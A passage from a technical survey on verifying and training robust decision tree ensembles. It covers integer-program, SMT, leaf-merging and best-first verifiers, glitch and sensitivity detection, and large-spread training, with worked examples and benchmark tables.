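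Kantchelian and colleagues search for the nearest input that receives a different class. They express the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which consists of a quantity to minimise and a list of linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. General-purpose solvers can find its exact optimum.

The program has one 0-1 variable for each distinct test, equal to 1 if the test holds. In the small ensemble, let p₄ stand for x1 ≤ 4, p₅ for x1 ≤ 5 and q for x2 ≤ 6. Any input with x1 ≤ 4 also has x1 ≤ 5, so the program includes the constraint p₄ ≤ p₅. The program also has one variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Constraints connect the leaf variables to the tests and force exactly one in each tree to be 1, so they don't need to be declared as 0-1 variables, which reduces the solver's work.

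The trees here have one test each, so we can write the score without leaf variables. Tree 1 outputs 4p₅ − 1, tree 2 outputs 2q − 1 and tree 3 outputs 3 − 4p₄, which add up to

4(p₅ − p₄) + 2q + 1.

Because p₄ ≤ p₅, this is never below 1. No input gets class B, however far it is from (5, 5). The constraint excludes the two empty combinations of leaves that made VoTE's first bound too loose.

In the modified ensemble, where tree 2 outputs −3 if x2 > 6, the score becomes 4(p₅ − p₄) + 4q − 1. It is negative only if q = 0 and p₄ = p₅. The distance from (5, 5) is also linear in these variables. Lowering x1 to 4 takes a change of 1, raising it just above 5 takes almost none, and raising x2 just above 6 takes a change of 1, so the total change is p₄ + (1 − q). Its smallest value among inputs with a negative score is 1, for inputs just beyond (5, 6). For a margin, only the larger of the two changes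 counts, so the program minimises an extra variable that is at least as large as each of them. The result is again 1, so the input (5, 5) is stable for every margin up to 1 and for none above it.

The same program can minimise the number of changed features or the Euclidean distance. On handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues found that tree ensembles needed the smallest changes of all the models they compared, including linear classifiers and a three-layer neural network, although the ensembles were competitive in accuracy.

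### Satisfiability solvers

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) presents VeriGB, a tool that translates the problem into a formula for an SMT solver, the kind of program that Sato and colleagues used to find ranges of violations. Here a solution is a violation of stability, meaning a permitted input that the model puts in a different class from the original input.

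An SMT formula can contain the feature values, so it could also include linear relations between pixels. For a rotated image, the formula could include the angle as a variable and require each pixel to lie between the two linear bounds that DeepG computes in terms of the angle. The solver would then reject many of the spurious counterexamples that a box allows.

SMT solvers can be slow. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the SMT solver Z3 with Gurobi, an integer-programming solver, on a problem about sudden swings in a model's output (described below). On a model with eight features, Gurobi averaged 0.78 seconds per feature and Z3 averaged 1,149. On a model with 22 features, Gurobi averaged 4.5 seconds per feature, while Z3 did not solve the problem for any feature within its 5,000-second limit. The problem covers the whole input space,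 so the gap may be smaller when checking stability around a single input.

### Leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues turn the ensemble into a graph. Each leaf that the perturbation set can reach becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a group of nodes that are all joined to each other. In an ensemble of K trees, a clique of K nodes contains one leaf from each tree and corresponds to exactly one cell.

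This follows from the lemma that boxes which overlap in pairs all share a common box. To see why the lemma holds, take the three leaves that (5, 5) reaches in the small ensemble, restricted to the box [3, 7] × [3, 7]:

| Leaf | Range of x1 | Range of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, x1 ≤ 5 | [3, 5] | [3, 7] |
| Tree 2, x2 ≤ 6 | [3, 7] | [3, 6] |
| Tree 3, x1 > 4 | (4, 7] | [3, 7] |

For x1, the highest lower end is 4, from tree 3, and the lowest upper end is 5, from tree 1. These two leaves overlap, so the lower end must come before the upper end. Everything between them, (4, 5], lies in all three ranges, because no other range starts later or ends earlier. The same argument for x2 gives [3, 6], so the three leaves share the box (4, 5] × [3, 6], which is the cell with score 7. The argument also holds for more leaves or features, since only two ends matter in each feature. It depends on the leaves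 being boxes, because other shapes can meet in pairs without all sharing a point, as the three sides of a triangle do.

The graph of the small ensemble has six nodes. Of the twelve possible edges between different trees, only one is missing, between x1 > 5 in tree 1 and x1 ≤ 4 in tree 3. This removes two of the eight combinations and leaves six cliques, one for each cell.

Listing all the cliques takes too long for large ensembles, so Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups. Within a group, they list every combination of overlapping leaves and treat each combination as a single new leaf, whose box is the intersection of the old ones. They then add up the groups' lowest outputs to get a lower bound. In the small ensemble, merging trees 1 and 3 gives three combinations, with outputs 2, 6 and 2. Adding the lowest of these, 2, to tree 2's lowest output, −1, gives a bound of 1. This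 is the exact minimum and proves that (5, 5) is stable. Merging trees 1 and 2 instead would leave the bound at −3, because these two trees have no contradictory leaves.

The merged groups can themselves be merged, level by level, until only one is left and the bound is exact. A verifier can stop at any level. Without merging, the bound is the one VoTE computes on a box. Chen and colleagues also use a slightly tighter version of this bound, which finds the lowest-scoring chain of leaves in which each leaf overlaps the next, but doesn't check whether leaves from trees further apart in the list overlap.

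They compared their method with Kantchelian's integer program on boosted ensembles. Features ranged from 0 to 1, and the margins and times are averages per sample:

| Data set | Features | Trees | Largest stable margin, exact | Time, integer program | Margin proved by merging | Time, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.049 | 0.06 s | 0.042 | 0.02 s |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 0.030 | 4.6 s | 0.026 | 0.1 s |
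| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 0.014 | 1,150 s | 0.012 | 12 s |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

Merging proved between two thirds and all of the exact margin, and on the largest model it was about 3,000 times faster than the integer program. The averages for merging cover 500 samples, but the integer program was so slow on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HIGGS that its averages there cover only 50, so the margins for those datasets are not strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues also tried letting the integer program's 0-1 variables take any value between 0 and 1. This was nearly as slow on the larger models and proved much smaller margins, such as 0.003 on MNIST.

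The MNIST margin of 0.011 is about 2.8 grey levels. It is an average over images, so it does not show how many images are stable at any particular margin.

### Best-first search

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) object in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that merging proceeds in very large steps. Merging 200 trees in pairs allows at most eight levels, and each level takes much more computation than the last, so the method often stalls after a few. It also does not choose the merges that would improve the bound. Their verifier, Veritas, takes many small steps and picks each one by its bound. Jain and colleagues later used Veritas to verify policies.

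As Devos and colleagues describe it, Veritas searches for the highest score by choosing leaves one tree at a time. For each partial choice, it adds the outputs of the chosen leaves to the highest output still possible in each remaining tree. It then continues with the partial choice that has the highest total. The search for the lowest score works the same way, using the lowest outputs and totals.

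In the small ensemble, the lowest total at the start is −3. Choosing either leaf of tree 1 raises it to 1, so one step is enough to prove stability. If Veritas continues, it can take the left leaf of tree 1, the right leaf of tree 2 and the left leaf of tree 3, which is a complete choice with a score of 1. No other partial choice has a lower total, so 1 is the exact minimum, and any input in the cell, such as (3.5, 6.5), has this score.

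These totals are the same bounds that VoTE computes after splitting a box along the leaves of a tree. Veritas differs from VoTE in its search order. It always processes the piece with the most extreme bound next, so, like silva, it must keep all open pieces in memory.

At any time, the search gives a bound on one side of the optimum. A complete choice of leaves gives a bound on the other side, since the optimum must be at least as good as the score of any real input. Veritas finds a complete choice sooner by multiplying its estimate for the remaining trees by a factor w between 0 and 1, which favours nearly complete choices in a search for the highest score. Each time it finds a complete choice, it can raise w and continue.

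According to Devos and colleagues, the highest score is then at most the score found divided by w. This is guaranteed only if the outputs chosen so far never add up to a negative number, and boosted trees have negative outputs. Suppose w = 0.5, and one partial choice has a sum of −10 and an estimate of 20 for the remaining trees. Its weighted total is −10 + 0.5 × 20 = 0, so the search would first return a complete choice with a score of 1 and conclude that the maximum is at most 2, although it could be 10. The unweighted totals of the open choices still give a valid bound.

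Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with Chen's merging on a boosted MNIST model of 50 trees with depth 5. For 1,260 pairs of an image and a target class, they used binary search, with ten seconds per step, to find the margin below which no change to the image can make the model predict that class. Veritas always gave a tighter bound on the score, which led to a larger proved margin in 15.5% of the searches and the same margin in the rest. In 99% of the searches, Veritas also proved that its margin was the best possible. It reached merging's best bound more than 1,000 times faster in 59% of the steps.

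Devos and colleagues also generated thousands of random problems on four tabular data sets, using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths of 3 to 8 and a time limit of 30 seconds. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as merging. When neither method found it, Veritas's upper and lower bounds were much closer together than merging's. Merging was at a disadvantage in this comparison of bounds because it was designed to give only one of them, and Devos and colleagues had added a simple version of the other.

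Veritas was not compared with VoTE or silva, on the grounds that these tools only check a margin of 1 and do not estimate the distance to the nearest counterexample. A binary search would have removed this obstacle, but the comparison has yet to be made.

### When time runs out

The methods differ most when a problem is too hard to finish:

| Verifier | Result of a complete run | Result if stopped early |
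|---|---|---|
| Integer program | nearest input with a different class | possibly such an input, but not the nearest |
| SMT solver | proof or counterexample | nothing |
| Merging of leaves | exact margin | a smaller proved margin |
| Veritas | exact highest or lowest score | bounds on both sides, usually with a concrete input |
| VoTE and silva | proof or counterexample | nothing |

Veritas can settle whether an input is stable before it finds the exact lowest score. If it has shown that the lowest score on a box is between 0.2 and 0.9, the input is stable. If it has found an input with a score of −0.1, that input is a counterexample. Finding an input with a score of 0.1 doesn't settle the question, but it shows that the prediction comes close to changing. With merging, a user who stops early gets no counterexample and cannot tell whether the input is unstable beyond the proved margin or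 the bound is loose.

All of these methods can handle the boxes from the image study, where every pixel has its own interval. Chen and colleagues state that their method works for any box, since only the first step, which discards the leaves outside the box, has to change. They used such boxes to find single pixels that can change the prediction for a digit, giving one pixel a wide interval and keeping the others fixed. Veritas accepts limits on each feature, and in an SMT formula each interval becomes two inequalities. In the integer program, the user drops the distance and fixes every test that has the same result throughout the box.

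Devos and colleagues use intervals that include the lower end point but exclude the upper one, whereas the image boxes include both. A user would therefore have to raise the upper end points of each box to the next larger number that the computer can represent.

A verifier can use binary search for rotations as well as for the margin. If the sets of angles are nested, it can search for the widest range on which it can prove stability, which would give an angle for each image instead of a verdict for one fixed range. Spurious counterexamples would still make some of these angles too small, because every verifier in the table would be working on the same boxes.

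### Verification times in 2025

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reused Kantchelian's integer program with the open-source solver SCIP on six tabular data sets. In one experiment, on random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9, verification time grew "exponentially or with some large polynomial" in both the depth and the number of trees. The experiment tested five values of each, which is too few to distinguish exponential from polynomial growth, although only exponential growth appears in the paper's conclusion.

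Each running time in this experiment covers a whole search for the margin at which about a tenth of the correctly classified samples become unstable. On the larger and more complex data sets, deeper forests reached this point at smaller margins, so running time could grow differently with depth if the margin were fixed.

A second experiment compared eight training methods at one margin per data set. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and on a given data set it took about 100 times as long for the slowest method as for the fastest. Most random forests took about ten times as long to verify as ordinary boosted ensembles. This agrees with the collision experiments, where VoTE verified boosted models faster than forests of the same size.

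The cause of this difference is unclear because the experiment tuned the number and depth of the trees separately for each training method, so the boosted ensembles and the forests may have differed in size. The paper suggests that size alone cannot explain the gap, but it does not test this with models of equal size. The boosted models that were fastest to verify were also less robust than most of the others.

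### Properties of the whole input space

Recent work has moved from stability around one input to properties of the whole input space, and much of it reuses the encodings above.

One of these properties is sensitivity, where two inputs differ only in selected features but receive clearly different outputs. In the modified small ensemble, (3, 6) scores 3 and (3, 7) scores −1, so a change in x2 alone can flip the class. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) proved that finding such pairs is NP-hard. They encoded the search as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities with only 0-1 variables. Naik and colleagues report that the tool works on reasonably large ensembles. They also describe a later integer program that handles larger ones, including models with several classes, and finds pairs that resemble real data.

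Chandra and colleagues look for glitches, places where the output swings up and back down, or down and back up, while a single feature rises slightly. Three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ with increasing values of this feature form a glitch of size α or more if the output changes direction at x and

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻| ≥ α.

The original small ensemble has a glitch even though its class never changes. With x2 = 5, the values 4, 5 and 5.1 for x1 give the scores 3, 7 and 3. Both jumps are 4 and the distance from the first input to the last is 1.1, so the glitch's size is about 3.6. The program that Chandra and colleagues print would not report this glitch, because it requires the class to change and change back, which their definition does not.

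They argue that instability alone is a poor sign of an error, because a model has to change its prediction somewhere. In the neighbourhoods of roughly 2,200 test samples from the ijcnn1 data, they found 258 cases of instability. In 35 of them, the training data already contained different labels within the same margin, so some change of class was to be expected. For another model, this was true of 389 out of 392 cases. A glitch is stronger evidence of an error. In a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant, the predicted likelihood fell and rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

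Their tool Vikriti searches for glitches using three copies of Kantchelian's variables, one for each input. The tested models had up to 1,000 trees, depths of up to 8 and hundreds of features. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, Vikriti found a glitch larger than 0.001 in 14 of 15 models, taking between 0.006 and 438 seconds. Five of the 15 searches for the largest glitch did not finish, but Gurobi still returned the best glitch it had found. A search in the neighbourhood of a single sample took less than a second.

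A single sensitive pair shows that a problem exists but not how common it is, so Naik and colleagues count sensitive regions. The thresholds together divide the input space into a grid, and each box of the grid is a region. A region is sensitive if changing at most d test results on the selected features leads to another region whose score differs by more than a gap G. In the original small ensemble, with d = 1 and G = 3, all six regions are sensitive to x1, because crossing either of its thresholds changes the score by 4. None is sensitive to x2, because crossing its threshold changes the score by only 2.

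XCount represents the trees as algebraic decision diagrams, graphs that store repeated parts of a function only once. A single diagram for the whole ensemble soon becomes too large for memory, so XCount builds a smaller diagram for each pair of test results on the selected features before and after the change. Fixing these results removes many branches. The same region can appear in several diagrams, so XCount estimates the total from random samples and removes duplicates. In the experiments, the estimate was guaranteed to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%.

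The test set contained 3,194 problems from ten data sets, with 10 to 100 trees and depths of 3 to 6. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak, an exact counter for logical formulas | 721 |
| ApproxMC, an approximate counter | 579 |
| One diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

XCount solved more than twice as many problems as the next best method, but fewer than half of them. Its success rate fell below 50% once an ensemble had more than about 400 distinct tests. Counting is thus feasible only for much smaller models than searching for a single glitch is.

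Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. The count does not measure this directly, because it treats all regions equally, regardless of their size or how many applicants they contain. If x1 runs from 0 to 10 in the small ensemble, the regions with x1 between 4 and 5 make up a third of the count but only a tenth of the input space. Counts from different models are also hard to compare, since each model has its own grid. When Naik and colleagues studied how regularisation, a penalty on complex trees during training, affects sensitivity, they built one grid from the thresholds of all the models. Stronger regularisation generally led to fewer sensitive regions.

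## Training ensembles that can be certified

The methods described so far verify an ensemble after training. Training can also prepare an ensemble for verification, either by making it stable on more inputs or by helping a verifier decide quickly whether it is stable. Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the other. For example, in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, forests trained for robustness took about as long to verify as ordinary forests.

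### Splits that allow for movement

Ordinary training tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes, often as measured by Gini impurity. If a share p of the training points on one side of a threshold belongs to class A, that side has impurity 2p(1 − p), which is 0 for a single class and 0.5 for an even mixture. A split's impurity is the average of the two sides' impurities, weighted by the number of points on each side.

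Robust training scores a threshold by the worst outcome, given that any point close enough to it may end up on either side. Suppose a feature has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4.8 for four points of class A and 5.2, 8, 9 and 10 for four points of class B, and each value can change by up to 1.

| Threshold | Impurity without changes | Worst-case impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 6.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

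A threshold of 5 separates the classes perfectly, but the points at 4.8 and 5.2 can swap sides, leaving three points of one class and one of the other on each side. With a threshold of 6.5, the point at 5.2 is always on the wrong side, but no point can cross. Ordinary training selects 5, while robust training selects 6.5.

If a points of class A and b points of class B can cross the split, there are 2^(a+b) ways to distribute them between its two sides. The impurity depends only on how many points of each class go left, so it can take at most (a + 1)(b + 1) values. GROOT, which Vos and Verwer published in 2021, finds the worst case with only constant extra work, according to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*.

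The same idea could help with the digits. The lighting offsets can push every blank pixel over a threshold of 0.5, but none over a threshold of 10. A worst-case criterion would distinguish between the two thresholds, but an ordinary one might not.

The 2025 comparison trained ordinary forests and GROOT forests on six data sets. It tuned the settings of both for accuracy and robustness, and these are the medians of up to seven runs:

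| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, GROOT | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Ionosphere | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| German credit | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Adult | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Card fraud | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

GROOT did much better than an ordinary forest on two data sets, somewhat better on a third and no better on the rest. The fraud result needs some caution because the ordinary forest may be an unusually weak baseline there. The margin for each data set came from a search for the change that makes about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions unstable, but on the fraud data the ordinary forest lost 87% of them.

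A model can also be highly robust because it mostly predicts the larger class. According to the paper, this may be true of some boosted models on the fraud data. GROOT handles only two classes, so classifying ten digits would require training one ensemble per digit against all the others.

### A verifier in the training loop

Ranzato and Zanella's *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees* (2021) uses a verifier to help score whole trees, whereas a split criterion evaluates one threshold at a time. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate trees, alters and recombines them, and carries the best ones into the next round. The score rewards both accuracy and the stability that the verifier has proved. This is practical because verifying a single tree takes time proportional to its size.

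Verifying an ensemble is slow, which limits how many candidates a training procedure can score. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* used Kantchelian's integer program to choose settings such as the depth and number of trees, after a faster approximate verifier gave inconsistent results. It verified each candidate only on the validation set, a small subsample of the data. GROOT forests still took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, so scoring took most of the time. On the wine, credit and Adult data, ordinary forests tuned this way were about as robust as specially trained ones, even without robust splits.

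### Retraining on counterexamples

After their experiments with rotated digits, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani suggested training on images with changes in both geometry and lighting. A verifier could pick such images more purposefully than random augmentation, because for every image that fails verification it returns a counterexample, a point that the model misclassifies. Devos and colleagues also mention adding counterexamples to the training set. The procedure would be to train, verify, add each counterexample with the label of its original image, and train again. This may take many rounds, since every new ensemble has new thresholds and can fail on different inputs.

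No published study appears to have tried adversarial training of tree ensembles with rotated or scaled images. For ordinary perturbations, the evidence is mixed. Kantchelian and colleagues added evading inputs to the training data in each round of boosting, and reported that this made the model harder to evade without reducing its accuracy. But in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani verified tree ensembles before and after adversarial training, and reported that the training had made them easier to attack.

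Adding random noise to the training data has no consistent effect on robustness either. In the 2025 comparison, training with noisy copies of the data raised a forest's robustness from 0.83 to 0.88 on the Ionosphere data but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.50 on the credit data.

Another approach, which Yizheng Chen and colleagues call booster-fixer training, repeatedly corrects a model using a verifier's counterexamples until the required property holds. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani doubt that it scales, because a single feature between 0 and 1 has 1,065,353,217 possible values as a 32-bit number. This count overstates the problem for a tree ensemble, because all inputs in a cell get the same prediction, so one counterexample per failing cell describes the error completely. The number of failing cells can still be enormous.

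Their own method leaves the model unchanged. They altered VoTE's property checker to record each failing box and then return Pass, so the search continues. The resulting tool, Iceman, flags new inputs in or near the recorded boxes as likely attacks. In four case studies on intrusion detection and related tasks, its detection performance was at least 98%.

Retraining on rotated images is also difficult because many counterexamples may be spurious. In the earlier example with two pixels, the box contains the spurious counterexample (10, 10). Adding it to the training data as class A would make the trees use splits on an input that no rotation produces. If real inputs of class B lie nearby, the new label would also be wrong for that region. The same could happen with digits. A 9 with a gap in its top looks like a 4, and a wide box can contain that image with the label 9.

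A filter could remove most of these spurious counterexamples. A counterexample is genuine if, at some angle, every pixel lies within the lighting offsets of the rotated image (2 grey levels below to 3 above). The program that builds the boxes already computes 1,001 rotated copies of each digit, so it could compare the counterexample with each copy. Alternatively, it could skip the box and add only rotated copies that the model misclassifies, but it would then miss failures that need a change in lighting.

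### Thresholds that keep their distance

None of these methods makes verification easier. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues designed a training method for low verification time, which restricts the thresholds so that the trees no longer interact. The statement in the 2025 comparison that nobody had designed such a method is therefore incorrect.

They illustrate the interaction with three voting trees that test the same feature at their roots, with thresholds 10, 12 and 17. The feature may change by up to 2. If its value is 11, lowering it to 10 makes the first tree vote for the wrong class, and raising it above 12 does the same to the second. No single value does both, so at least two trees always vote correctly. The ensemble is therefore stable on this input although two of its trees are not, and a verifier that checks each tree separately cannot establish this.

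This conflict cannot arise between the thresholds 12 and 17. An input with the value 14 can cross only the 12, an input with the value 16 can cross only the 17, and an input with the value 15 can cross neither. An ensemble is large-spread for a margin k if

|v − v′| > 2k

for every two thresholds v and v′ on the same feature in different trees. Thresholds within one tree may be as close together as they like.

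Trees 1 and 3 of the small ensemble break this rule because their thresholds on x1 are 5 and 4, and a margin of 2 requires them to be more than 4 apart. That is why the first bound on the box around (5, 5) was −3 although the true minimum was 1.

Now suppose tree 3 tests x1 ≤ 10 instead. On the box, x1 runs from 3 to 7, so tree 1 can output +3 or −1, but tree 3 always outputs −1. The branch taken in tree 1 doesn't affect tree 3's output, so a verifier can analyze the two separately. With tree 2, the lowest outputs again add up to −3, but this time the input (6, 7) reaches that score, with −1 from each tree. The input (5, 5) scores 3 and is therefore unstable.

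The same argument works in general. The permitted interval for each feature has length 2k, so it contains thresholds from at most one tree. Within the box, no two trees depend on the same feature. A single input can therefore give every tree its lowest output, so the sum of those outputs is the exact minimum. The bound that VoTE computes before any refinement would be enough to decide the question if the checker treated a negative lower end as proof of a counterexample instead of returning Unsure.

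For an ensemble that decides by majority vote, the verifier finds the smallest input change that makes each individual tree vote wrongly. If the limit applies to each feature separately, and a majority of trees can be made to vote wrongly within it, a single input can make them all do so. If the limit applies to a total, such as the sum of all changes, the verifier combines the smallest changes until they affect a majority of trees, then compares the result with the limit. For N nodes and m trees, the computation takes O(N + m log m) time.

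### Training and its cost

Ordinary forests do not meet the large-spread condition by chance. On the four data sets that Calzavara and colleagues used, every pair of trees in an ordinary forest violated it, because the trees reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from a forest is also NP-hard.

The training method therefore changes the trees. It first trains a forest with several times as many trees as needed and picks one at random to start the ensemble. It then repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a fixed number of rounds, it discards the tree and tries another. For larger ensembles, it can first divide the features into groups and train separate trees on each, since trees without common features cannot conflict.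 Too many groups reduce accuracy because each tree then uses only a small part of the input.

These are the results for 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6, at the largest margin for each data set. Features run from 0 to 1, and each problem has two classes:

| Data set | Margin | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
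| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Malware (REWEMA) | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The restriction did not reduce accuracy on the digits but reduced it by 0.10 on the malware data. Robustness rose in every row, although the method is not designed to increase it. Calzavara and colleagues explain that attacks are harder to construct when the thresholds are far apart.

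On the digits, silva took 14,448 seconds and used 64 GB of memory for the ordinary forest, and left 190 images undecided. CARVE, the verifier for large-spread ensembles, decided every image for the large-spread forest in 129 seconds with 0.03 GB. The two tools verified different models by design, since the method's speed comes from the model as much as from the tool.

### Boosted trees

Boosted trees add scores instead of counting votes, so an attacker has to weigh how much changing a tree's score shifts the total against how much perturbation the change requires. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* shows that this trade-off disappears when each feature has its own perturbation margin, because the attacker can then force every tree to its worst reachable leaf at once. Verification then takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

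Verification stays NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles when the limit is on the number of changed features, the sum of the changes or the Euclidean distance. The preprint proves this by translating the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, each number gets its own feature and a tree with one test, which outputs the number if the feature exceeds it and 0 otherwise. All features start at 0.25, the changes may add up to at most 8, and the class flips when the score reaches 8.

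Raising the first two features just above 3 and 5 takes a total change of slightly more than 2.75 + 4.75 = 7.5 and gives a score of 8, so the input is unstable. With a target of 7, the smallest total change that gives a score of at least 7 is still 7.5, which is now over the budget, so the input is stable. In general, an attack exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target. The paper also gives an algorithm for these limits that is fast when the budget is a small whole number, such as when an attacker can change at most three features.

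The method trains ensembles with an extension of LightGBM, a common library for boosted trees. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees may not use any threshold on the same feature within 2k of it. Training can run out of permitted splits and stop early, but with a per-feature margin the ensembles were as accurate as ordinary boosted models, and with the other limits their accuracy was at most 0.03 lower. On the web spam data, a large-spread boosted ensemble of 101 trees reached an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.85 for large-spread voting.

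The speed-up varied widely. For 500 Fashion-MNIST images at a margin of 0.015, silva took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary boosted model, while the new verifier took 4 seconds on a large-spread model of the same size. There was no gain on the digits, where both took 3 seconds at a margin of 0.03 and silva was faster at 0.01, taking 1 second against the new verifier's 13. The paper gives no clear explanation for this.

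Robustness did not always improve. When the changes to a Fashion-MNIST image could add up to 0.15, the large-spread model was robust on 66% of the images, compared with 72% for the ordinary model. The large-spread model was noticeably smaller in such cases. The paper recommends considering robustness when choosing settings.

### Room for thresholds under rotation

Nobody appears to have trained large-spread ensembles for rotated images, so any account of what the condition would require for such images is inferred from its definition rather than taken from published results.

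At a margin of 0.015, thresholds in different trees must be about 8 grey levels apart, so more than 30 trees can test the same pixel. A rotation can give a pixel an interval that spans 100 of the 256 grey levels. Thresholds in different trees must then be more than 100 levels apart, so at most three trees can test the pixel, for example with thresholds at 20, 121 and 222. For an interval of 130 grey levels, at most two trees can. Each of these trees may still place several of its own thresholds close together.

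The pixels with the widest intervals are at the edges of strokes, and these often distinguish one digit from another. An ensemble could spread its tests over other pixels, but the loss in accuracy is unknown. Twenty CatBoost trees of depth 5 have at most 100 different tests, so each test could use a different one of the 784 pixels.

Splitting the range of angles would relax the condition. For pieces of 0.25°, the widest pixel intervals that Yang and colleagues measured were about 32 grey levels, or 37 with the lighting offsets, which allows seven trees per pixel. Each digit would need 40 boxes for a 10° range, but a verifier could decide each box in a single pass through the trees.

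The condition is also useful when it holds only in some boxes. If no pixel's interval in a box contains thresholds from two trees, the first bound is exact for that box. In other boxes, the bound is still sound and VoTE can refine it. Spurious counterexamples would remain in either case, because wider gaps between thresholds do not change which images a box contains.
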